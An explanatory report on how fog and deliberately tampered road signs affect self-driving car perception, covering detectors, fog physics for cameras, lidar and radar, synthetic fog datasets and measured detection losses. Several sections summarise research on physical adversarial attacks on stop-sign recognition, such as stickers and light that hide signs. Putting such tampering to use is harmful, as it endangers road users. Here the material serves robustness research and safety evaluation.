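# Robustness of autonomous vehicle perception to fog and to tampered road signs

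## What does a self-driving car perceive, and how can fog or an altered sign mislead it?

A self-driving car's perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, signs and free road, which it updates many times a second. The car steers and brakes according to this list. Most perception software today consists of models trained on examples. To train a model to recognize pedestrians, engineers collect pictures of them, mark the pedestrians, and let a training procedure find the patterns, instead of describing a pedestrian in code. These models work well on scenes that resemble their training examples but can fail on other scenes.

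Fog makes a scene differ from the examples a perception system was trained on. It reduces the contrast in a camera image and scatters the light that a laser scanner sends out. People can also deliberately alter a road sign so that software misreads it, by putting stickers on it or shining light at it. Both are problems of robustness, which is how well a system keeps working when its input changes, but they call for different measures.

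### From the camera image to the brakes

A self-driving car's camera usually captures 20 to 60 images a second, according to *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of 66 studies. At 30 images a second, a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour moves about 45 centimetres between images. Each image is a grid of numbers for colour and brightness, and at first the sign fills only a few of its cells.

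An object detector is a neural network that takes a camera frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a class ("stop sign", "car") and a score. A one-stage detector such as YOLO locates and classifies objects in a single pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies them, which is slower but usually more accurate. Finding signs in camera images and identifying their type is called traffic sign recognition, and it is common in ordinary cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of the function for at least 13.

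A car should not stop because of one box in one frame, since detectors make momentary mistakes. A tracker therefore links the boxes over time. It predicts where the sign will appear in the next frame, matches the new box to that prediction, and can keep track of the sign through a few frames in which the detector misses it. The car also needs a rule for when it has enough evidence to act. In *AdROD* (2026), a paper on hardening detectors against attack, a simulated car starts its stop procedure once the detector has found the sign in at least three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. The car slows to 5 km/h and then halts before the line. The small test car in *RACF* (2026) decides when to brake from its accumulated detections and an estimate of the distance to the sign. That estimate is a weak point for a car with a single camera, which has to infer depth because it can't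 measure it directly.

After perception, a prediction module forecasts where other road users will go, a planner selects a path and speed that fit the forecasts and the rules, and a controller turns the plan into steering and brake commands. Even perfect perception would not guarantee that the car stops. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in a simulator that leaves out perception errors, and counted a run as a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Standard planners, which had no explicit access to the traffic rules, succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of cases. One planner's rate rose from 5.9 to 72.3 per cent after the researchers added signs to its input and trained it on rule-abiding drives, but it still failed in more than a quarter of runs.

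### What lidar, radar and a map contribute

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a precise three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It measures distance and speed well and copes better with bad weather. Cameras supply colour, texture and information about what objects are. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Select the Right Combination of Sensors to Match Application Needs* (2026), no single technology combines geometric accuracy, an understanding of the scene, robustness to weather and cheap close-range detection. Many cars therefore use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate.

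Lidar can confirm that a stop sign is a flat plate on a pole 22 metres away, and radar may return an echo from it. But the word on the plate is distinguished by colour and brightness, so the car relies almost entirely on its camera to read it.

A stored map can supply some of what the sensors miss. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes high-definition maps as holding the fixed parts of the scene, such as road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. They can also hold stop lines, and the lidar-centred system in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) handles traffic signals by linking them to the stop lines in its map. A car whose map includes a stop line has a reason to brake even when its camera misses the sign, but the map can't help with a temporary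 sign that it doesn't include. Some newer systems build the map from their own sensors as they drive, and *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) treats this technique as a target for attackers in its own right. Whatever degrades the sensors can also degrade such a map, so it is not an independent check on them.

### How a detector learns, and what its scores mean

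To train a detector, people draw a box around every sign in a large collection of images and label its type. The network processes each image and produces its own labeled boxes. A formula called the loss function measures the difference between the two sets of boxes as a single number, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal weights, often many millions of them, to reduce that number. After many repetitions, the network links patterns of pixels to labels. It can use any patterns that lower the loss, and these may differ from the ones a person would use to recognize a stop sign (red, eight sides, four letters).

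Each box has a confidence score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 means "right nine times in ten" only if somebody has checked this on similar data, and on unfamiliar images a network can give a wrong answer a high score. Engineers set a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a stop sign scores 0.8 on a clear day and 0.4 in mist. The system discards the sign in mist, even though the network responded to it. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would keep the sign, but it would also keep a red advertisement mistaken for a stop sign with a score of 0.38, so a lower threshold reduces missed signs at the risk of more false ones.

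Average precision (AP) grades a detector without requiring a choice of confidence threshold. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the real objects the detector finds with how many of its reports are right. For example, a detector might make five reports on a set of test images that contains four stop signs. Sorted from most to least confident, the reports are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. At each correct report, AP takes the share of reports so far that are right, which is 1 out of 1, then 2 out of 2, then 3 out of 4. The detector never finds the fourth sign, which counts as zero. The average over the four signs is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69, an AP of 69. If fog hides one more sign and moves a false report up the order, so that the list becomes right, wrong, right, the average is (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0) / 4 and AP falls to 42. AP figures from different benchmarks are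 not directly comparable, because benchmarks differ in the details, especially in how closely a box must overlap the true one to count as right. AP also covers all thresholds, whereas a car on the road uses only one.

A high average precision (AP) is evidence that a detector works well on images like those in the test, which usually come from the same collection as the training images, with the same cameras, cities and seasons. If few of those images show fog, failures in fog barely lower the average. For example, if five images in a thousand show fog, a detector can fail on all five and still get 99.5 per cent of the images right.

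### Inputs nobody chose and inputs somebody did

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data a model was trained on, such as an image of dense fog given to a detector trained on clear-weather pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misread it, often while people still read it correctly. Researchers call this a physical attack when the alteration is made in the world, as with stickers or light on a sign, and reaches the model through the car's own camera. The two categories overlap, since a sign covered in odd stickers is also unlike most training pictures, but an adversarial example comes from a search for alterations that cause the model to fail.

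Fog affects the whole scene, including the sign, the car ahead and the lane markings, and it obscures distant objects more than near ones. Its effect on a light beam depends on measurable physical quantities, such as the density of the droplets. A tampered sign changes only a small patch of the image, but an attacker can try thousands of patterns for that patch on a computer and print the most harmful one.

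Fog and tampering call for different measures of error. Let f be the model, x an image, y the correct answer and L the loss. For fog, the natural measure is the average of L(f(x), y) over the foggy scenes a car is likely to meet. For tampering, it is the largest value of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S, where S is the set of changes an attacker could make to the image. A detector that reads a stop sign correctly under 9,999 of 10,000 sticker patterns has an excellent average, but that average is no protection against an attacker who can find the remaining pattern. The worst case is also harder to measure, because a tester who finds no successful attack may just have searched badly.

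Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of frames or trials in which the attack has its intended effect. The per-frame and per-trial rates can differ widely. If a camera films an altered stop sign in 100 frames and the detector misses it in 60, the per-frame rate is 60 per cent. If the car drives up to the same sign ten times and runs the stop line once, the per-trial rate is 10 per cent. The intended effect also varies. A hiding attack stops the system from recognising a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there.

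The gap between an attack's success rate in single frames and in whole trials can be wider than in this example. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed attacked stop signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance bands. They then fed those rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and brakes, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The most effective attack, a sticker method from 2018, succeeded in 71.2 per cent of frames, but none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in any run. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and the attacks were weak just before that point. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found its attacked sign in 90.4 per cent of frames, so the tracker had already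 registered the sign by the time the car needed to brake.

The 71.2 per cent figure mostly reflects the effect of distance. It equals the unweighted average of the percentages of frames missed in the nine distance bands, and the detector, an older version of YOLO, missed even the untouched sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. The same average for the untouched sign is 66.4 per cent.

Tampering with stop signs can still be dangerous. The simulation dropped detections at random, but real misses probably come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike. A tracker handles a run of misses less well than scattered ones. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, also attributes most of the protection to the tracker, which suggests that a car with a weaker tracker would do worse. In the simulation in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), altered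 signs delayed automatic braking and the car drove past the sign. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks in their 2023 study to account for the car's braking distance and the size of the sign in the image, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points.

### Who is responsible when perception fails

The consequences of a missed sign also depend on whether a person is supposed to be watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels. According to *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the person drives and monitors at Levels 0 to 2, even when a Level 2 system is both steering and controlling speed. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be available to take over on request. At Level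 4 the system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none on any road in any conditions.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Drivers "must constantly supervise" these systems, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, so in principle the driver should catch a missed stop sign. How well this supervision works in poor visibility is at issue in a US investigation of Tesla. A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver supervising it. The levels describe what the driver and the car each do, not how well the car performs. A Level 4 car may have better perception than a Level 2 car, but its level alone doesn't prove that.

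Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. SAE International gives the example of a motorway feature restricted to fair weather and good lane markings. Conditions can change during a drive, and a car can leave the domain gradually. In another SAE example, a Level 3 system that requires visible lane lines meets a short stretch where they are obscured. It continues for a while using its map, its other sensors and the car ahead. When the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the person to take over. Fog poses the same problem, and the system must also assess the fog using sensors that the fog has impaired.

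UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules require these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft rules required manufacturers to describe each system's operational design domain, including weather and lighting. The draft set no quantitative performance requirements, so it included no minimum rate at which a car must detect a stop sign in fog. Manufacturers have to use the evidence they can produce to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

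## What does fog do to cameras, lidar and radar?

Fog consists of water droplets, most of them between about 1 and 40 micrometres across, which scatter light. When a camera is pointed at a road sign, the droplets scatter some of the sign's light out of the line of sight, so the sign looks dimmer. They also scatter daylight into the line of sight, which adds a pale haze over the sign in the image. Scattering affects lidar differently and hardly affects radar.

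### The fog equation for cameras

Uniform fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light in every metre, at a rate given by the extinction coefficient β. At β = 0.03 per metre, that fraction is about 3 per cent. The share of light left after d metres, called the transmission, is t = exp(−βd).

The same reasoning gives the veil. Let L be the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. A thin slice of fog at distance x, with thickness dx, scatters daylight worth Lβ dx towards the camera, and the fog in between reduces this to Lβ exp(−βx) dx. Adding up all the slices between the camera and the object gives L(1 − exp(−βd)), or L(1 − t). If R is the object's brightness in clear air, the camera records

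I = R × t + L × (1 − t).

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used this standard daytime model to add fog to street photographs. Objects close to the camera look normal because t is nearly 1. As distance increases, t falls to nearly 0 and only fog is visible.

A detector depends on differences in brightness, such as the one between the white letters of a stop sign and the red around them. Both are at the same distance, so they have the same transmission t and the same veil. Subtracting one brightness from the other cancels the veil and leaves (R₁ − R₂) × t, so t is also the share of the original contrast that survives. Visibility is the distance V at which this share has dropped to 5 per cent. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = ln 20 / β, or roughly 3/β. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres, which means a β of at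 least 0.003 per metre. A French road standard sets the limit at 400 metres, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020).

At β = 0.03, visibility is about 100 metres, and a sign 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or 22 per cent, of its contrast. Suppose that on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 the sign's letters measure 200 in clear air, its red background measures 60, and deep fog measures 180. The camera then records about 184 for the letters and 153 for the red. The gap has shrunk from 140 steps to 31, which is still usable. At β = 0.12, visibility is 25 metres and the sign at 50 metres keeps exp(−6), or 0.25 per cent, of its contrast. Letters and background both round to 180, so no software can recover the word from that frame. At 15 metres, about the distance the simulated car described earlier needed to brake from 30 miles per hour, the sign would keep 17 per cent of its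 contrast in this denser fog.

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar light left from 50 m (there and back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 22% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.12 | 25 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

Researchers don't agree on names for these densities. Chaar and Weidl (2026) call fog with β = 0.03 "light" in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, while Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) call it "moderate" in *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset. Results from different studies can be compared only by β or visibility, and even then only roughly.

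If β, L and the distance are known, one can solve the equation for R to remove the fog from the picture. But this requires dividing by t to undo the loss, which amplifies the random errors (noise) in each pixel along with the contrast, by a factor of 4.5 when t is 0.22. The veil adds to the noise, because the number of photons that reach a pixel fluctuates, and the veil's light increases this fluctuation without adding any information about the object. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *SynFog*, stretched the contrast of a real foggy photograph and found more noise where the fog was denser.

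### Lidar loses light twice and gets false echoes

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so the share of light that survives is exp(−2βR) for an object at distance R. At β = 0.03 and 50 metres this is exp(−3), or 5 per cent. Using the same β for a camera and a lidar is reasonable in thick fog. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter of Daimler cite a laboratory study in which the loss did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres once visibility fell below 500 metres, and most car lidars work at about 905 nanometres. A lidar's range depends on whether the echo stands out from the detector's noise, and so also on laser power and how well the object reflects, rather than on the 5 per cent threshold used to define visibility.

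The second problem is that droplets reflect some of the pulse straight back to the sensor. Each droplet returns very little light, but the nearest ones return the most, because the strength of an echo falls with the square of the distance even in clear air. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) describes the received signal as the sum of a sharp peak from the solid object and a broad hump from the fog in front of it. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo gives the right distance as long as the peak is higher than the hump. In thicker fog the hump is higher, and the lidar reports a point in mid-air a short way ahead of the car. In one case the paper calculates, this happens with an object only 30 metres away.

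In one real foggy scene that Hahner and colleagues show, false points appear only on the right of the road, where open space lies behind the guardrail and no solid surface returns a stronger echo than the fog. On the left, a hill does. Some lidars can also report the last echo of each pulse, which more often comes from the object. This reduces the false points but still leaves many.

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four lidars in a French fog chamber that sprays droplets of natural size and monitors visibility. A person walked away from the sensors with a panel that reflected 90 per cent of the light, until no point on it could be detected. When visibility was below 40 metres, all four lidars lost the panel well before 25 metres. This is consistent with the equation, which predicts that at 40 metres' visibility 2.4 per cent of the light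 survives the trip to an object 25 metres away and back. The panels got wet in the chamber, which probably made them easier to detect, so they treat the distances as upper bounds. Dark clothing reflects far less light than the panel did. Newer lidars may do better than these four, but increasing the power is not a simple remedy, because car lidars usually work at the limit of what is safe for eyes. In the chamber, high power settings also tended to overload the detector in clear air and light fog.

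### Radar, and two less common cameras

Car radar mostly works at 77 to 81 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, a hundred times the size of the largest common fog droplets. Particles that much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little of the signal. The loss depends mainly on how much water the air contains. *Impact of atmospheric impairments on mmWave based outdoor communication* (2018) gives a water content of about half a gram per cubic metre for fog with 50 metres' visibility, and describes the resulting loss as usually minor. Srivastav and Mandal (2023), in *Radars for Autonomous Driving*, compared standard formulas for a 77-gigahertz radar and a 905-nanometre lidar, and found heavy losses in fog for the lidar and practically none for the radar. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data in their dataset unchanged for this reason.

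Rain weakens radar signals more than fog does because raindrops are much larger than fog droplets. In heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, a 77-gigahertz signal loses around 10 decibels per kilometre, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). At that rate, it loses about a fifth of its power over a 100-metre round trip.

Radar lacks sharpness. Srivastav and Mandal give an angular resolution of 1 degree for the newest type of car radar and 1.5 to 4 degrees for older ones, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 degrees horizontally for lidar. At 50 metres, 1 degree spans 87 centimetres and 4 degrees span 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. Two people standing side by side can merge into one echo. The older type also doesn't measure height, which makes it hard to distinguish a stopped car from a bridge above the road. Smooth surfaces reflect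 radar waves like mirrors and create false echoes from empty places. However, radar measures speed to within about 0.1 metres per second, and in dense fog it can warn that something large is ahead and closing fast, even when the camera can no longer detect it.

Gated cameras and thermal cameras fall between these extremes. A gated camera sends out a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, which keeps out the glare from nearer droplets. Fog still weakens the flash on the way out and back, as it does a lidar pulse. A thermal camera records the heat that people, animals and engines give off. It needs no lamp or daylight, but it is of little use for reading signs because the paint is nearly the same temperature as the metal around it. *Seeing Through Fog*, a large 2020 collection of real bad-weather recordings, includes data from both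 kinds of camera, as well as from ordinary cameras, lidar and radar.

### How researchers make synthetic fog

Labeled images of real fog are scarce. Fog is unpredictable, fewer people and vehicles are out in it, and nobody can photograph the same traffic scene with and without it. Researchers can instead use the equations above to compute how fog would have changed already labeled data from clear weather.

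Sakaridis and colleagues added simulated fog to Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes taken with pairs of cameras, and called the result Foggy Cityscapes. The fog equation needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and most of the work is finding that distance.

1. A matching program compares the left and right images. Near objects shift more between the two than far ones, and the shift gives the depth.
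2. The depth map has holes and gross errors, so a second program repairs it. It divides the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fits a flat plane to each patch that has enough good depth values. Every other patch takes over the plane of a patch that is close by and similar in colour.
3. Depth counts metres straight ahead of the camera. The program converts it into distance along the line of sight, which is longer towards the edges of the image.
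4. It computes t = exp(−β × distance) for each pixel.
5. It smooths these values while keeping their edges in line with the edges in the photograph, so that the fog behind a car does not spill over the car's outline.

The program then estimates the fog brightness L from the photograph, ideally from the sky, and blends it with the photograph according to the equation. The labels don't change. Each scene comes in five versions, with β from 0.005 to 0.06. Sunny scenes gave poor results because their sharp shadows remained visible in the fog. The researchers therefore kept only 550 images for the carefully labelled part of the dataset, those with an overcast sky and a plausible value for L.

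Hahner and colleagues simulate fog in lidar data by altering a clear-weather recording point by point. Each point has a distance R and an intensity. The program multiplies the intensity by exp(−2βR) to get the object's echo in fog. It then calculates the fog's own echo every 10 centimetres from the sensor to the object and takes the highest value. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place and only gets fainter. Otherwise, it moves to the distance of the fog's peak and takes on that peak's intensity. The program then shifts the moved points by a random factor between one half and two, because they would otherwise form a perfect ring around the car. Some inputs are guesses, since lidar makers don't publish all the details of their optics. The program also assumes one reflectivity for every surface, which the researchers tuned until the intensities resembled those in real fog.

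### What the recipes leave out

Both recipes assume uniform fog, but real fog often drifts in banks. For patchy fog, the product βd in the exponent becomes the sum of β over every metre of the path. A bank 12.5 metres deep with β = 0.12, in otherwise clear air, reduces the contrast of an object behind it as much as 50 metres of uniform fog with β = 0.03. An object in front of the bank keeps its full contrast, and one inside it may appear and disappear from frame to frame. In a study with 48 participants, *Into the Fog* (2024) found that patchy fog looked more realistic than uniform fog in video but less realistic in still pictures. A tracker works on video, so it may be the part of the software that uniform synthetic fog tests least well.

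The equation has a bigger problem at night, because it uses a single fog brightness L for the whole image. That is roughly right under a daytime sky, but at night headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them, so its brightness varies across the image. Droplets also deflect most light only slightly, so some of the light that the equation counts as lost still reaches the camera, as a halo around each lamp. Xie and colleagues model these effects by simulating the paths of individual light rays through the fog, from several lamps at once, and then simulating the noise of the camera's sensor. The method is so slow that their dataset has only 500 scenes. Half of the scenes in Panwar and colleagues' dataset are set at night, but their fog comes from the single-brightness equation.

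Errors in the depth map cause errors in the fog. At β = 0.03, an object that the map places 10 metres too far away loses an extra quarter of its remaining contrast. The sky causes the worst mistakes. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) found that one program for filling in lidar depth maps placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, where a quarter of its blue would show through fog that should hide it completely. Mohamed and Huang's own method, Clear2Fog, estimates depth from the photograph alone. It also makes the fog grey, as it was in more than 2,000 real pictures they analysed, whereas earlier methods often gave it a blue or green tint. Computer-rendered scenes avoid the depth problem because the distance to every object is known, but their streets are artificial as well as their fog. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) made 25,000 such scenes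 for *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*.

None of these methods of simulating fog covers water on the sensor. The fog equation describes the air between the object and the lens, where the effect of fog grows with distance. A film of droplets on a lens or a lidar cover blurs near and far objects alike, and it can remain after the car has left the fog. Good results in synthetic fog therefore do not show that a detector can cope with a wet sensor.

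### How well synthetic fog stands in for real fog

Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers train a model on synthetic fog and check whether it improves on real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues further trained a network that assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or sign, using 498 synthetic images, and tested it on 101 real foggy ones. The overlap between predicted and correct areas, averaged over the classes, rose from 34.9 to 37.8 per cent. It reached only 36.2 per cent with a cruder repair of the depth map used to add the fog, so the more careful repair accounted for about half of the gain. The test set is small, and half of it came from the web.

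Hahner and colleagues tested five lidar detectors in real dense fog. Training with their synthetic fog raised the average precision (AP) for cars by 1.0 to 4.6 points at the medium difficulty setting. A simpler simulation from 2020, fitted to measurements in a 30-metre fog chamber, delivered more than half of that improvement in most cases. Hahner's more physically accurate simulation added about one point or less beyond that. Synthetic fog evidently resembles real fog in some ways, but the gains are modest, and they don't show that a detector would score the same in synthetic fog at 100 metres' visibility as on a real road at the same visibility.

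More realistic simulated fog helps in some tests and makes no difference in others. Xie and colleagues made two foggy versions of the same scenes, one with the standard equation and one with their ray simulation, and trained the same fog-removal network on each. They then used each network to clean up real foggy photographs and ran an object detector on the results. On photographs from Zurich, average precision was 59.7 with the standard equation and 69.7 with the ray simulation. On the *Seeing Through Fog* recordings, it was 55.3 with both.

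In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Xie and colleagues filled a glass box 1.5 metres long with mist, photographed a colour chart at many fog densities, and simulated the box in software. The colours in their simulation changed with density in the same way as in the photographs, but the colours from the standard equation did not. However, they had darkened the box and lit it with lamps from the side, and the standard equation was never meant for such night-time conditions. The result confirms that the equation is weak at night, but it is little evidence of how the equation performs in daylight over a hundred metres of road.

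## How much does object detection lose in fog?

A camera-based detector trained in clear weather can lose anywhere from almost none to two thirds of its average precision (AP) in fog. The loss depends heavily on how thick the fog is and how the researchers obtained their foggy images.

### Camera detectors in real and synthetic fog

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. They then tested them on 490 images of real fog from ACDC, a collection of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three were versions of YOLO, and the other two were Faster R-CNN and DETR, an early transformer-based detector. Four of the five lost at most 0.2 per cent of their average precision (AP) in fog, and DETR lost 3 per cent. The AP of the most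 accurate detector, YOLO11m, rose slightly, from 68.2 to 68.8. At night, the same detectors lost between 50 and 63 per cent.

This doesn't show that fog is harmless. The AP gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, although the foggy images contain 2,134 cars and only 23 buses. YOLO11m scored seven points higher on buses in fog than in clear weather, which may well be chance. Without the buses, its average falls from 70.1 to 68.6. The comparison also mixes the effect of fog with every other difference between the two datasets, because the clear-weather score comes from BDD100K. ACDC's clear-weather pictures of the same places would have made a better baseline. ACDC doesn't report the visibility in its foggy images, so the fog may have been fairly light.

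Detectors lost much more in synthetic fog. Chaar and Weidl trained YOLOv12m on 8,100 clear images recorded by Waymo's cars and tested it on 4,800 others, with and without synthetic fog, counting only objects within 100 metres. AP fell from 42.4 in clear images to 33.8 at β = 0.03, where visibility is 100 metres, and to 14.1 at β = 0.12, where it is 25 metres. Much of the loss in the thickest fog is unavoidable, because an object 40 metres away keeps less than 1 per cent of its contrast. The fog densities are approximate, because the distances used to compute the fog came from a network trained on images from a different camera.

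Panwar and colleagues ran a similar test on vehicles in their simulated dataset, where the distances are exact. A YOLOv8m model trained on clear images lost 19 per cent of its AP at 165 metres' visibility, 34 per cent at 100 metres and 61 per cent at 50 metres.

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, the first large robustness benchmark for driving detectors, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested detectors on 15 kinds of image distortion at five strengths each, and separately on Foggy Cityscapes. Faster R-CNN lost nearly half its AP in fog at β = 0.02, where visibility is still 150 metres. They also found that the size of the change to the pixels poorly predicts the harm to detection. Fog changes almost every pixel but preserves much of the local structure, and random noise in a few pixels can do more harm.

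| Study | Detector | Test images | β (per metre) | AP, clear | AP, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahin and colleagues | YOLO11m | 490, real fog | unknown | 68.2 | 68.8 |
| Mahin and colleagues | DETR | 490, real fog | unknown | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Chaar and Weidl | YOLOv12m | 4,800, synthetic fog on real images | 0.03 / 0.06 / 0.09 / 0.12 | 42.4 | 33.8 / 25.5 / 18.8 / 14.1 |
| Panwar and colleagues | YOLOv8m | 7,188 per density, simulated | 0.018 / 0.03 / 0.06 | 69.2 | 56.1 / 45.9 / 27.2 |
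| Michaelis and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Foggy Cityscapes | 0.005 / 0.01 / 0.02 | 36.4 | 30.2 / 25.1 / 18.7 |

Detectors lost quite different shares of their AP at the same β. At β = 0.03, Chaar and Weidl's detector lost 20 per cent and the one tested on the simulated dataset lost 34 per cent, perhaps partly because half of the simulated scenes are set at night. The 2019 figures use a stricter form of AP, which also requires closely fitting boxes, and Cityscapes contains many small objects. The table therefore can't show whether detectors have become more robust to fog since 2019.

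*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 detectors, old and new, on everyday photographs. Scores on clean images rose over the years, but scores under each detector's most harmful distortion did not improve as much. That distortion may not be fog, so this is only indirect evidence about how detectors perform in fog.

### How well results in synthetic fog carry over to real fog

Test sets of real fog are small. ACDC has about 1,000 foggy images in total, ten times as many as Sakaridis and colleagues had. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tested on 442 foggy samples from *Seeing Through Fog*, with visibility between 20 and 100 metres. In sets this small, a few objects can change the result. YOLO11m found 45 per cent of the 238 people in the ACDC fog images, with a margin of error from chance of about 6 percentage points either way.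 There were only 23 buses, so detecting one more or one fewer changes the result for buses by more than 4 points.

Synthetic and real tests probably also differ in which objects they count. Synthetic foggy images keep the labels from the clear originals, including labels for vehicles that the fog hides completely. In photographs of real fog, people can draw boxes only around the objects they can find. This would inflate scores in real fog and may explain part of the gap between results on ACDC and on synthetic fog.

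Researchers often use synthetic fog to rank models, which requires only that the models rank in the same order in real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* for models that assign each pixel to a class. They trained the models on Cityscapes and compared their scores on artificially fogged Cityscapes images with their scores on ACDC's real fog. The correlation was only 0.349, so the synthetic scores accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in the real ones. Artificial frost predicted the scores in real fog better, with a correlation of 0.680. The average over all 15 artificial distortions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on ACDC, so synthetic tests seem to measure general robustness better than robustness to fog in particular.

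However, the artificial fog in that test is a haze pattern that ignores distance, unlike the fog in Foggy Cityscapes, and the models were not object detectors. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023), which uses physically based fog, reports that its detectors behaved consistently in synthetic and real bad weather. Detector rankings in distance-based fog may therefore be more trustworthy, but a small lead in synthetic fog is weak evidence that a detector will also do better on a foggy road.

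### Which objects detectors miss

In the ACDC test, all five detectors lost between 9 and 13 per cent of their AP for people, but all except DETR lost less than 1 per cent for cars. People are smaller than cars, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance.

Mohamed and Huang found the opposite order in synthetic fog. A Faster R-CNN trained on a quarter of their clear images lost 29 per cent of its AP for vehicles, 23 per cent for pedestrians and 19 per cent for cyclists. One possible reason is that the vehicles in their images were further away on average, and fog reduces contrast more at greater distances. Neither result separates the effect of object type from that of distance, which would require comparing people and cars at the same range.

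Detectors in fog mostly fail by missing objects rather than by reporting ones that aren't there. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. In the simulated dataset of Panwar and colleagues, recall fell from 62 per cent in clear weather to 25 per cent at 50 metres' visibility, while precision fell only from 81 to 69 per cent. For every 1,000 vehicles, the detector missed roughly 377 in clear weather and 747 in fog. False reports fell from about 150 to 115 because the detector made far fewer reports overall. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found the same pattern for a detector that looks for drones.

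False detections can still increase with some detectors. Faster R-CNN found a slightly larger share of the cars in ACDC's foggy images than in BDD100K, but its precision for cars fell from 48 to 35 per cent. Fog may not be the cause, since the detector's precision was even lower on ACDC's rain and snow images. The drop may instead come from differences in the two datasets' streets or labels.

### Why AP can hide missed objects

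AP depends on how a detector's reports rank by score, not on how high the scores are. Suppose a detector finds all ten cars in a set of clear images, with scores of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95, and makes two false reports that score 0.30. Every correct report ranks above the false ones, so the AP is 100. Now suppose fog multiplies every score by 0.6 and hides the lowest-scoring car completely. The other nine still rank above the false reports, so AP falls only to 90. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector goes from finding all ten cars to finding only three, with scores of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.57.

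In some tests of real detectors, fog reduced recall by a larger share than AP. In Chaar and Weidl's thickest fog, AP fell by 67 per cent and recall fell by 79 per cent, from 36.3 to 7.6. For people in the ACDC test, YOLO11m's AP fell by 10 per cent and its recall by 18 per cent. But DETR's recall for people fell by less than its AP, and in the simulated dataset the two fell by about the same share in dense fog.

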